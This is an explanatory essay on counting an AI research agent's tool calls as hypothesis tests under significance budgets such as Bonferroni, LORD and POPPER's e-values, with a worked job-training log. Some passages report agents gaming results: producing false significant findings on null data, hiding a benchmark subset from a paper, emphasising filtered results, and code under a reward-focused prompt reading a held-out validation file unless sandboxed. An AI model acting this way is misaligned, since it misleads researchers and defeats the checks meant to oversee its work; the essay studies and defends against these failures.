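# Deciding Which Tool Calls by an AI Research Agent Count as Hypothesis Tests

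## Significance budgets and the log of an agent's actions

An AI research agent is a system built on a large language model that carries out at least one stage of a research project and chooses its own next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) excludes systems in which a person drives every step and the model only answers prompts. Much of the work given to agents is data analysis. A researcher provides data files and a question, and the agent opens the files, writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises until it settles on a result to report. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, used coding agents regularly.

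An analyst who tries many analyses on one data set will eventually get a "significant" result by chance. The usual protection is a significance budget, a total allowance for false positives that all the tests share. Each test uses up part of the allowance. Calculating these parts requires a list of tests, but an agent's log records everything it did, including plots, tables of averages and fitted models alongside t-tests. Someone has to decide which log entries count as tests and therefore use up part of the budget.

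### P-values and false positives

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that some effect is zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines the p-value as the probability of data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the analysis hold. Suppose half of a group of volunteers receives job training and a year later earns $90 a month more than the other half. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the training did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap of $90 or more, in either direction, in about 3% of repetitions of the trial. It is often misread as a 3% probability that the training is useless. A large p-value does not establish that there is no effect.

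Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p falls below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists, and a test of a true null hypothesis at this threshold has a 5% chance of producing one. Here, a formal test is any procedure with a stated null hypothesis that produces a p-value or an equivalent verdict.

The 5% error rate applies to the whole procedure behind a result, including the decision to run that test and report it. Patra and Jha describe a school district that measures 20 outcomes of a reading app and reports the most impressive one. The reported interval no longer has its stated reliability, even though it was computed correctly. They also simulated studies with no real effect in which the researcher checks the data 100 times as they come in and stops at the first p below 0.05, and 37.6% of these studies ended in a false positive. An agent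 usually has all its data from the start, so its repeated looks are at different slices and summaries of a fixed data set. False positives arise in the same way, because the agent has many chances to get a lucky result and reports only one.

### Error rates over many tests

Take 20 independent tests, each at 0.05, with no real effect anywhere. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.36, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. In general, for $m$ independent tests at threshold $\alpha$, the chance is

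$$1-(1-\alpha)^m .$$

For a hundred tests, as Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, notes, it exceeds 99%.

Statisticians call the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests the family-wise error rate, and the family is the set over which they control that rate. A count of tests can overstate this chance as well as understate it. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but outcomes measured on the same people tend to be related (someone who works more hours usually earns more). For ordinary two-sided tests, this makes the chance lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case of one test run 20 times on identical data, the chance is still 5%, because all 20 results are the same.

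The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, each test must reach $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05 however the tests depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and 20 times 0.0025 is 0.05. The drawback is lower power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A test that would detect an effect 80% of the time at 0.05 detects it only about 41% of the time at 0.0025. Adding a test to the family makes every other test harder to pass, so the choice of which tool calls to count already matters with this method.

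Many researchers accept a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If $V$ is the number of false positives and $R$ the number of findings, it is the average, over repetitions of the whole study, of

$$\frac{V}{\max(R,1)},$$

where the $\max$ only prevents division by zero when there are no findings. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, give an example with 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. At a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%, an analyst can expect about 8 real findings and about 5 spurious ones, so roughly 40% of the findings are false. Keeping the false discovery rate at 5% allows a few errors as long as they are diluted among many true findings.

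That leniency disappears when no effect is real. Every finding is then false, so the fraction of findings that are false is 1 whenever there is any finding, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. A data set with no true effects is therefore a severe test of any budget.

### Budgets for tests that arrive one at a time

The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most $\alpha$ times its rank divided by $N$, and declares that one and all smaller ones findings. The analyst must have all $N$ p-values before declaring any of them a finding. An agent that chooses each analysis after seeing the previous result cannot supply them, because neither the agent nor its user knows how many tests there will be.

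A crude solution is to halve the threshold each time: 0.025 for test 1, 0.0125 for test 2, and so on, so that the thresholds never add up to more than 0.05. By the tenth test the threshold is about 0.00005. Javanmard and Montanari (2018), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, mention this scheme mainly to point out its low power.

In *Alpha-Investing*, Foster and Stine proposed a significance budget that can grow. The analyst starts with a small amount of "wealth" and chooses a threshold for each test as it comes. In Javanmard and Montanari's notation, a non-significant result in test $j$ at threshold $\alpha_j$ reduces the wealth $W$ by $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$, and a significant result increases it by a reward $b_0$. For example, suppose $W = 0.005$ and $b_0 = 0.045$, as in their simulations. A test at threshold 0.002 lowers the wealth to about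 0.003 if the result is non-significant and raises it to 0.050 if the result is significant. The possible reduction from a test can't exceed the current wealth, so an analyst who keeps getting non-significant results has to use ever smaller thresholds.

Foster and Stine proved control of a slightly different quantity, the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings, which is a weaker criterion than the false discovery rate proper. Javanmard and Montanari obtained the stronger guarantee for a broad class of such rules, given independence conditions on the p-values. Their own best-known rule is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". In the version that Sargsyan uses, the threshold for test number $t$ is

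$$\alpha_t=\gamma_t W_0+(\alpha-W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

In words:

- $\alpha_t$ is the threshold that the p-value of test $t$ must meet.
- $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate, say 0.05.
- $W_0$ is the starting wealth, some amount between zero and $\alpha$.
- $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3,\dots$ is a list of non-negative weights, fixed in advance, that never increase and add up to 1. They spread each sum of money over the tests that follow it.
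- $\tau_j$ is the position in the sequence at which finding number $j$ occurred, and the sum runs over all findings before test $t$.

The term $\gamma_t W_0$ is this test's share of the starting wealth. Each earlier finding adds a share of its $\alpha-W_0$ reward, and that share is largest for tests run just after the finding.

Sargsyan traces the rule through five invented p-values with $\alpha=0.05$ and $W_0=0.005$. With the weights that Javanmard and Montanari suggest, $\gamma_1$ is about 0.054 and $\gamma_2$ about 0.012. Test 1 has a threshold of 0.00027, and its p-value of 0.00009 counts as a finding. For test 2, the starting wealth contributes only 0.00006, but the reward for test 1's finding contributes 0.045 times 0.054, which raises the threshold to 0.00247. Test 2's p-value of 0.048 would pass at the usual 0.05 but fails here. The threshold drops to 0.00057 for test 3, whose p-value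 of 0.00001 passes, and rises to 0.00290 for test 4. Test 4 finds nothing, and neither does test 5, whose threshold is back down to 0.00093.

LORD's guarantee requires the p-values of true null hypotheses to be independent of one another and of the other p-values. According to Javanmard and Montanari, this fails when an analyst reuses the same data for a new hypothesis or chooses the new hypothesis based on earlier outcomes. An agent working on a single data set does both. Javanmard and Montanari also offer a modified rule that holds under any dependence, but its thresholds shrink as the total number of tests grows, whatever the tests find. Under either rule, the threshold depends on $t$, the number of tests so far. Sargsyan's software enforces the bookkeeping by making it impossible to run a registered test without updating the budget, but someone must still decide which of the agent's actions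 count as tests and so increase $t$.

### What a tool call is, and what the log holds

A language model by itself only produces text. Gunsilius and colleagues explain that it becomes an agent through tool calling. The model writes text in a set format that names an action, such as running a script, and gives the details the action needs. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and appends the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes more. Then the cycle repeats. Here, a tool call means one such action together with its output. A run is one pass from the opening instructions to the final answer, and the log (or trace) is the record of all messages, tool calls and results in a run.

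Deciding which tool calls count as hypothesis tests is hard because each call's result is appended to the model's context and becomes part of the input for every later step. A box plot or a table of averages can therefore influence the analysis even if it contains no p-value. A peek is any view of the outcome data that can influence which analysis the agent runs or reports next.

Human analysts' peeks at the data mostly go unrecorded. People glance at a chart, or try a regression and drop it, and a month later they remember the version that worked. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) point out that studies that give one data set to many research teams typically see only each team's final analysis. In their own experiment, they gave AI agents opposing beliefs about a disputed question, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each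 agent fit ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two camps had nearly identical results after round 1, but the gap widened over the later rounds and again with the final choice. Each report presented one model, and 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by another AI, but only the log shows the other 99 models and the order in which the agent fit them.

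Logs also help catch faults. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, built an automatic auditor to detect four kinds of methodological flaw in AI-run machine-learning research. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when given the logs and code as well. In one of the runs they examined, the code showed that an agent had evaluated its method on a subset of the benchmark it was given, a fact missing from the finished paper.

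A log still has limitations. Outsiders often cannot get it. Of 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces of their runs. A log also covers only one run. If a user reads the result, rewords the instructions and starts again, the user has made a data-driven choice that neither run's log records as a statistical step. Gunsilius and colleagues set that problem aside by assuming that the instructions do not depend on the data, and a budget for one run requires the same assumption. Finally, the log shows what a call returned but not which part of it influenced the agent's next call. If a table lists averages for 18 outcomes and the next call analyses earnings, the earnings row may have prompted that call, or the agent may have planned it from the start.

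### The worked log

The log below is an invented example for comparing the rival counting rules. Its setting adapts a simulation by Gunsilius and colleagues into a job-training trial. The trial has 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half at each site gets the training. Nine outcomes are recorded both six and twelve months later, which makes 18 in total. The nine are employment, hours worked, earnings, financial security, food insecurity, debt in collections, psychological distress, health, and enrolment in further training. The simulation generates the outcomes without using the treatment, so every true effect is zero and any significant effect of the training is a false positive. When asked for a compelling finding on data of this kind, four leading agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time.

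"Earnings" in the log means earnings at twelve months, and "arm" means the trained or the untrained group.

| Call | What the agent runs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the codebook | Names and descriptions of the variables |
| 2 | Count missing values | One count per variable |
| 3 | Histogram of earnings, arms pooled | The spread of earnings over all participants |
| 4 | Table comparing the arms on age and education | Averages for each arm |
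| 5 | Table of all 18 outcome means by arm | 36 averages, no p-values |
| 6 | Box plot of earnings by arm | Two boxes side by side |
| 7 | Regression of earnings on treatment and covariates, printed in full | An estimate, standard error and p-value for the treatment and for each covariate |
| 8 | The same regression for women only | The same kind of printout |
| 9 | Call 8 rerun after a coding error is fixed | A corrected printout |
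| 10 | The regression of call 9 with log earnings as the outcome | The same kind of printout |
| 11 | t-test of earnings among women | The difference between the arms and one p-value |
| 12 | Call 10 with different standard errors | The same estimates, new p-values |

Only call 11 has "test" in its name, but calls 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12 each print a p-value for the effect of training and several more for age, education and the other variables in the regression. Call 5 prints no p-value but lets the agent compare the arms on 18 outcomes at once. If each of those comparisons were a formal test at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be up to 60%. Call 9 repairs a mistake, so it may be a new test or a correction of the same test.

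Zhao and colleagues faced the same difficulty before there were agents. In their example, an analyst clicks through charts of census data and runs one explicit t-test at the end. They argue that by then she has implicitly tested at least one other hypothesis, and perhaps four, by looking at charts and letting them guide her. An implicit test in this sense lets the analyst, or the agent, judge whether an effect seems to be there without producing a formal result.

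The threshold for call 11, the t-test, depends heavily on the choice of rule. Under Bonferroni, it is 0.05 if the t-test is the only member of the family and 0.0042 if the family has 12 members. Under LORD, with Sargsyan's settings and no earlier findings, it is 0.00027 if the t-test is the first call to be charged and 0.000018 if it is the eleventh. LORD also handles plots poorly. A charged histogram would move $t$ forward without supplying a p-value, so it could use up budget but never add to it.

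Under a narrow rule, only formal tests count against the significance budget, while under a broad rule, every call that accesses the data counts. Should this log count as one test because it contains one t-test, as twelve because it has twelve lines, or as some other number?

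## Charging only formal test calls

The narrow rule charges every tool call that carries out a formal test. A budget formula such as LORD sets the size of each charge. The rule charges no other calls, even those that display the outcome data in full.

The case for the rule is mostly practical. A p-value either appears in the output or it doesn't, so two auditors, or two programs, should get the same count from the same log. Counting takes almost no effort and doesn't require judging why the agent made a call. The rule also avoids having to fit plots into LORD. And checks for missing values or miscoded variables, which a careful analyst does anyway, don't use up any of the agent's error budget.

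Charging only formal test calls also addresses a real habit of agents. A computational biologist who used DiscoveryAgent on genetics data found that it often jumped to running large numbers of statistical tests, then emphasised the results that passed strict filters instead of presenting the work as exploratory (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026). Under the narrow rule, each of those tests uses up budget.

Several recent systems charge only for formal tests. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON, a relative of LORD that estimates from the p-values so far how many of the tested null hypotheses are true, and spends budget on each hypothesis it formally tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) charges the budget once for each round that accepts or rejects a proposed update. A language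 model first assesses the proposal and adjusts the fraction of the remaining budget that the round may spend, but the assessment uses none of the budget.

### A budget that the program enforces

Sargsyan's architecture is the strictest version of the rule. In its case studies, an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model, and each hypothesis is that some change, such as rescaling the inputs, beats a baseline. The language model writes the code for the change, and the harness runs the statistical test.

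The budget is stored in a "Research monad". In the programming language Haskell, a monad is a construct that can pass a state from each step of a program to the next. Here the state holds the remaining wealth, the positions of earlier findings and the number of tests so far. The testHypothesis operation calculates the LORD threshold from that state, compares the p-value with the threshold and updates the state. Haskell's type checker rejects any program that would test a hypothesis without the update. A formal test is defined as whatever goes through testHypothesis, so the harness never has to identify tests in unfamiliar code.

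Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them true effects, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.05, LORD reduced the false discovery rate from 41% to 1.1%, below the 5% target, but also reduced power from 64% to 29%. The simulation draws the p-values of true null hypotheses directly from a uniform distribution, so it tests the budget's arithmetic but not how an agent arrives at its p-values.

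The latest version adds a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the false discovery rate stays below its target under four conditions:

1. The p-value of a true null hypothesis falls at or below any level $t$ with probability $t$.
2. Each threshold depends only on what happened before the test.
3. The p-value of a true null hypothesis is independent of everything that happened before the test.
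4. The thresholds never overspend the budget.

Correct bookkeeping ensures that the conditions on thresholds and spending hold, but it doesn't help meet the other two, which concern the data and the test.

For example, one case study used LORD to test five proposed improvements to a classifier. The starting wealth was 0.025, which gives thresholds falling from 0.00134 for test 1 to 0.00017 for test 5 if there are no findings. Sargsyan's original harness used a t-test on cross-validation scores, which come from repeatedly splitting the same data into a part for fitting and a part for scoring. Three of the five improvements had p-values between 0.00004 and 0.00009 and passed. But the t-test had treated thirty overlapping splits as independent observations. A permutation test on separate held-out rows gave p-values between 0.125 and 1, and nothing passed. Each analysis counted as five tests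 against the budget. In a separate check with no real effects, the t-test rejected the null hypothesis 37% of the time at a nominal 5% level, while the permutation test rejected it 4.9% of the time.

To ensure independence, the harness reserves a different set of validation rows for each hypothesis before any testing. The agent can then plot and model its own portion of the data freely, because the p-value comes from rows that no earlier decision used. This reduces the sample size, since with $m$ hypotheses each test gets roughly $1/m$ of the validation data. On a larger data set, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the system found all three real improvements and neither of the two null ones.

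This protection fails if the agent's code can open the validation file. Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox that removes the file from the environment where the code runs, and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was given the file's exact path. One prompt rewarded validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation data it could find. Every working program written under that prompt read the file without the sandbox, and none could with it. Programs written under ordinary instructions never attempted to read the file. The sandbox is still a standalone component, and the current release doesn't use it. The release passes the generated code only the data it should have, but no operating-system restriction stops that code from reading other files.

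The budget also does not account for some choices that involve no test. Sargsyan notes that the language model could write an artificially weak baseline that would make almost any change look like an improvement.

### One p-value per experiment

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, a system that gives the agent more freedom. It tests one broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", through a series of narrower experiments. A design agent proposes a sub-hypothesis that should be null if the main hypothesis is null. Another model discards proposals that are not relevant enough. An execution agent then writes and runs Python code until it has a p-value, and POPPER counts only that p-value.

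POPPER's accounts use e-values instead of thresholds. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis: if the null is true, the bettor cannot expect to gain, so a large payout is evidence against it. POPPER converts each p-value with the calibrator

$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1 .$$

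This is a valid e-value because a true null hypothesis gives a uniform p-value, and the average of $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ over $p$ from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. With $\kappa=1/2$, the e-value is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. POPPER multiplies the e-values of successive experiments and validates the hypothesis once the product reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 10 for an error rate of 10%. If the null hypothesis is true and each e-value is valid given the earlier data, the product averages at most 1 no matter when the agent stops. A non-negative quantity with that average reaches 10 at most 10% of the time.

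A fruitless test is penalized here too, because any p-value above 0.25 shrinks the product. In the ZAP70 example, experiment 1 had $p=1$, which gives an e-value of 0.5. Experiment 2 had $p=0.0088$, an e-value of 5.33, which raised the product to 2.67. Experiment 3 failed to produce a p-value. Experiment 4 had $p=0.00047$, and the reported product is 30.78, well past 10. But experiment 4's e-value is about 23, which should bring the product to about 61. The reported figure fits only if the failed experiment also halved the product, as if its p-value had been 1. POPPER's published algorithm leaves failed experiments out of the product, and this discrepancy shows that even a system with one p-value per experiment needs a rule for attempts that produce none.

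The execution agent typically takes up to 14 steps in an experiment. Huang and colleagues defined eleven classes of action to describe these steps and had GPT-4o label 80 sampled runs. The table applies POPPER's accounting to the eight classes that involve work on the data or the test.

| Class of action | What the agent does | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect dataset | Looks at dimensions, columns and sample rows | None |
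| Visualize data | Plots distributions and relationships | None |
| Retrieve data | Extracts the portion relevant to the hypothesis | None |
| Prepare data | Cleans and groups data, computes summary statistics | None |
| Fit model | Fits a model to test relationships in the data | None, unless the agent reports its p-value |
| Implement test | Runs a formal test | One per experiment, for the reported p-value |
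| Fix errors | Corrects bugs in the test | None |
| Inspect test | Checks the p-value, effect size and sample size | None |

After seeing a test result, the agent may check the test's assumptions and refine its approach. A run can therefore contain several p-values, but only the reported one enters the product. If the code fails to produce a result, the agent can retry up to a set limit, and these retries don't count as tests.

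Huang and colleagues measured the false positive rate on data whose columns they had shuffled to remove any real relationship. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a target of 10%, the rate was 10.3% on DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from six fields, and 8.2% and 8.5% on two sets about gene regulation. Power was 64%, 58% and 59%, respectively. The weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku had a false positive rate of 23% on DiscoveryBench. On the interleukin-2 set, it validated 78% of false hypotheses and 84% of true ones. These results are from 2025 and the models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. But both models used the same budget formula, so the difference must come from the experiments and p-values they supplied.

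Even the Sonnet result is less reassuring than it looks. If POPPER used $\kappa=1/2$ on DiscoveryBench, as in the ZAP70 example, a single experiment could reach a product of 10 only with a p-value of 0.0025 or less. With valid p-values, a series of up to three experiments, the limit on DiscoveryBench, would then validate a false hypothesis only about 1% of the time. The measured rate was ten times that, which would mean the conservative calibrator was masking substantial invalidity in the p-values.

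Free looks at the data may not be the main cause of failure. When Huang and colleagues classified 128 failed runs, 36% involved a misinterpreted p-value and 9% an incorrectly implemented test. In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether they affect the activity of RAB39A itself in one type of white blood cell, and got a tiny p-value for the wrong question. Huang and colleagues found no p-hacking, but they defined it as manipulation and selective reporting, which excludes an agent that looks at a plot and then chooses a sensible test.

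### Correcting over a declared family

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the narrow rule to a batch of tests instead of a running budget. The system looks for reasons an AI model fails on a benchmark and then tries to repair the model. It measures many signals for each benchmark question, such as how uncertain the model was, and tests which signals are associated with wrong answers. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, or a counterpart for e-values, across "the declared test family". Heatmaps and plots of the signals are used only for interpretation and aren't part of the family.

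Which calls the system declares as tests can determine whether a finding is significant. In a case study on reading charts, the system took 26 measurements, forwarded nine signals for screening, and found one significant, with a p-value of about one in a million. That result would be significant whether the correction counted nine tests or 26, but a weaker one might not be. At a 5% target, a lone finding needs a p-value of at most 0.0056 among nine tests and 0.0019 among 26. If the system forwarded the nine because they already looked promising, a signal with $p=0.003$ would pass only because the other 17 measurements were left out of the count.

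The agent writes one to three hypotheses from the surviving signals. For each, it freezes a contract that fixes the claim, the cases it applies to, the test, the expected direction and the minimum effect. This stops the agent from changing the test after seeing its result. But by default, the test runs on the same exploration cases that suggested the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues provide for a sealed set of cases but did not use it in their experiments, because it held too few examples of each kind of failure to detect real effects reliably.

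Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence for the repairs, because they compare each final repair with the original model on unseen cases. Accuracy on those cases rose from 49.2% to 79.7% on the chart task and from 43.0% to 60.2% on an audio benchmark. None of the proposed explanations for the audio benchmark had passed its test, so the researchers report a useful repair without a confirmed cause.

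### Recognising a formal test in code

In Sargsyan's harness, only a test can produce a verdict, so tests are identifiable when they run. An ordinary agent can write any code, so an auditor has to find the tests in the log. Searching the log for a list of function names, such as those for t-tests and chi-squared tests, fails on some very common calls.

Regression is the most common borderline case. Statistical software usually prints a p-value beside every coefficient, even if nobody requested it, for the null hypothesis that the coefficient is zero. Under POPPER's classes, a regression would count as fitting a model. Yet *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of regression coefficients among the 17 kinds of hypothesis test in its benchmark for statistical agents, and many published findings in economics are such p-values. The definition of a formal test also supports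 charging for the regression, since the printout has both a null hypothesis and a p-value. But the charge then depends on formatting. If the agent prints only the estimate and its standard error, the call is not charged because no p-value appears, even though in a large sample the agent can see that an estimate more than about twice its standard error is significant at 0.05.

Confidence intervals are easier. Suppose the job-training programme raises earnings by $90 a month, with a 95% interval from $9 to $171. The interval excludes zero, which is equivalent to a two-sided p-value below 0.05, so the call has returned a test result and the rule should charge it. LORD needs the p-value itself, but an auditor can usually calculate it from the interval. The interval is $162 wide, or about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about $41. The estimate is then 2.18 standard errors from zero,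 and $p$ is about 0.03.

A hand-written test is harder to detect. In one of POPPER's experiments, the agent tested whether the stretch of chromosome around the gene MAK16 contains unusually many variants linked to immune traits. It counted the variants there and in 500 random stretches of the same length, then computed an empirical p-value from the comparison. This is a legitimate permutation test, but an agent can write one with a loop and a few counts, without calling any function with "test" in its name. Searching the output for "p-value" finds the test only if the agent labels the number.

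Program verification is more thorough. *Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether Python code uses statistical tests correctly. Each supported library function has a hand-written contract that states what the test assumes and what the analyst may conclude from its result. The analyst adds matching annotations to the code, and an automatic prover checks for gaps. The logic behind the tool keeps a history of the tests a program has run. *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (2022) applies that logic to a program that runs two tests and reports only the lower p-value. The proof fails because the reported conclusion requires that only one test was run, and the history contains both.

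The narrow rule needs a history of that kind, but this approach is still some way from working on agents' logs. The loop around MAK16 has no contract unless someone writes one. The tool doesn't cover programs that rely heavily on data structures built while the code runs, and the analyst has to write the annotations, which here means the agent under audit. Speed is a smaller problem. Checking a standard comparison of two groups took 11 seconds, and checking one of seven groups, with 21 pairwise comparisons, took 88 seconds.

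### P-values computed after free looks

Suppose an auditor could recognise every formal test perfectly. The narrow rule would still have a loophole, because a p-value computed after free looks at the data is not valid given those looks. For a true null hypothesis, LORD and POPPER both need

$$P(p\le t \mid \text{everything the agent had seen when it chose the test})\le t .$$

An ordinary p-value satisfies this only without the condition after the bar. Take an agent that prints the estimate and standard error for each of many outcomes, and then runs a formal test only where the ratio is above 2. If the test uses the same data and the same standard errors, every test it runs will be significant at 0.05. The log may show a single charged test with a p-value of 0.03, and given what the agent had already seen, a value below 0.05 was certain. (One remedy is to replay the agent on resampled data,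 as Gunsilius and colleagues do.)

None of this requires bad intentions. The example analyses used to train Fisher-R1, an agent that Miao, Mu and colleagues built for reliable hypothesis testing, follow a fixed workflow: two rounds of exploration, a check of assumptions, and only then the choice of method. In one training task, which compares the response times of two groups of servers, a rank-based test gives $p=0.018$ and a t-test gives $p=0.071$. The rank-based test is the right choice because the response times are heavily skewed. But an agent that ran both tests and preferred the smaller p-value would report the same result. Charging formal tests catches that agent because it ran two, but misses one that saw a clear gap in a plot and then chose the test most likely to confirm it.

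Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that claims made with an agent's help lack the analyses that would have refuted them, which nobody ran or published. The narrow rule adds to this problem because an agent can look at a bar chart and drop an unpromising subgroup without changing the count.

Each of the three systems has a safeguard against free looks, and each safeguard has a gap.

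| System | Condition that a free look breaks | Safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargsyan's architecture | The p-value of a true null is independent of the past | Separate validation rows for each hypothesis, and a sandbox | The current release does not invoke the sandbox |
| POPPER | The choice of sub-hypothesis and test uses no data from the data set about to be tested | The design agent works from metadata | The execution agent sees the data before it chooses the test |
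| EvalRx | The p-values are valid given how the hypotheses arose | Frozen contracts and an optional sealed set of cases | The experiments tested hypotheses on the cases that had suggested them |

POPPER's gap is the least obvious. Its proof assumes that each e-value has an average of at most 1 given the data from earlier experiments. According to Huang and colleagues, this holds if the choice of sub-hypothesis and test relies only on that earlier data and on metadata, such as the names of tables and columns. The design agent mostly meets this condition. Its prompt also includes example rows from each table, but a few rows are unlikely to reveal an effect. The execution agent is the bigger problem, because it looks at the data before picking a test to suit their distribution. The design agent also has access to the earlier p-values, so a later experiment that returns to the same table is no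 longer using fresh data.

Sargsyan's approach is the soundest of the three, provided the sandbox runs, because it has held-out rows, so what the agent looked at doesn't matter. Charging only formal test calls is safe in this approach only because of those rows.

### The worked log under the narrow rule

The rule can be applied to the worked log in at least two ways, depending on whether the regressions count alongside the t-test. There is a third if the auditor waives call 8 because of its coding error. Each reading gives a different threshold for call 11, the t-test of earnings among women. The LORD column uses Sargsyan's earlier settings, with a starting wealth of 0.005 and no findings before call 11.

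| Reading of the rule | Calls charged | Count | Bonferroni threshold for call 11 | LORD threshold for call 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only functions named as tests | 11 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00027 |
| Any call that prints a p-value for the treatment | 7 to 12 | 6 | 0.0083 | 0.000035 |
| The same, with call 8 waived | 7, 9 to 12 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.000041 |

A count of six fits the definition best, with each regression counted as one test and the p-values for age, education and the other covariates ignored. Leaving out call 8 is hard to justify. Sargsyan's system and POPPER both exempt code that fails to return a result, but call 8 ran and printed a p-value, which the agent read before looking for a bug. If such calls were exempt, an agent that checked its code only after disappointing results would get extra attempts that weren't counted.

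POPPER would probably treat all twelve calls as one experiment and count only the p-value the agent reported. To support the hypothesis on its own at an error rate of 5%, that p-value would have to be about 0.0006 or less. Sargsyan's system would not count a test until the agent submitted a claim to testHypothesis. The harness would then compute a new p-value from participants who do not appear in the log.

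The worked log has no such participants, since the agent had all 2,000 from the start. Calls 1 to 6 do not count as tests under any reading, even though call 5 produced a table of 36 averages and call 6 a box plot of earnings. The agent had seen both before it ran any regression on earnings, and neither the 0.05 threshold nor the 0.0083 threshold accounts for that.

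## Plots and summary tables as unannounced tests

Under the narrow rule, the agent reads the 36 averages in call 5 of the worked log for free. The argument for charging that call is that looking at data can do the work of a test. It has four premises:

1. The output depends on the outcome data, so chance affects what it shows.
2. The agent notices a pattern in the output.
3. The pattern influences which analysis the agent runs or reports next.
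4. The agent then calculates a p-value as if it had chosen that analysis in advance.

Viewing a plot or summary table makes a later p-value understate how easily chance could have produced the result if four conditions hold: the output contains outcome data, the agent sees it, what the agent sees influences which test it runs, and the test uses the same data. If any condition is false, viewing the output doesn't invalidate the p-value. For example, a codebook contains no outcome data, and an agent can't notice a pattern in a plot that it saves but never opens. If the agent would run a planned regression regardless of what a table shows, the table hasn't influenced its choice of test. A p-value from fresh data is valid however the agent arrived at its hypothesis.

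### One test of the largest gap

Suppose the agent reads call 5, picks the outcome with the largest gap between the arms and runs a single t-test on it. (The outcomes have different units, so "largest" means largest relative to its standard error.) That test is significant whenever at least one of the 18 comparisons would have been. With no real effects and independent outcomes, the chance of this is

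$$1-0.95^{18}\approx 0.60 .$$

The narrow rule counts one test, with a supposed false positive rate of 5%.

On pure noise, this procedure usually produces a significant result, because the smallest of 18 independent p-values is below 0.038 half the time. If the agent reports $p=0.03$, it should instead have reported about 0.42, which is the chance ($1-0.97^{18}$) that the smallest of the 18 would be 0.03 or lower. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the selected outcome would need a p-value below about 0.0028, which is also the Bonferroni threshold for 18 tests.

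For this log, 60% is probably too high, because the outcomes are related. If each six-month outcome exactly matched its twelve-month version, only nine distinct comparisons would remain. If those nine were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%, still about seven times the nominal 5%.

Call 5 prints no standard errors, but the agent can often still work out which gap is largest relative to its standard error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the averages are enough. With 1,000 people in each arm, employment rates of 60% and 64.5% imply a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is about 2.1 standard errors and $p$ is about 0.04. For earnings, the agent also needs to know how much they vary, which it saw in the histogram from call 3. Neither call runs a test, but together they give the agent nearly everything it needs for a t-test of earnings.

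### Forking paths

An agent can do all this in good faith. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researchers can have a multiple comparisons problem even if they run only one analysis and stated their hypothesis in advance. The problem arises when the details of the analysis depend on the data, even if no one is consciously fishing for results. FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* traces the problem to the many statistical hypotheses that can represent one scientific hypothesis. For example, "Training raises earnings" could mean earnings at six or twelve months, among everyone or only women, in dollars or logarithms. These choices give eight possible tests, and an agent that has seen the data can pick a sensible one without running the other seven.

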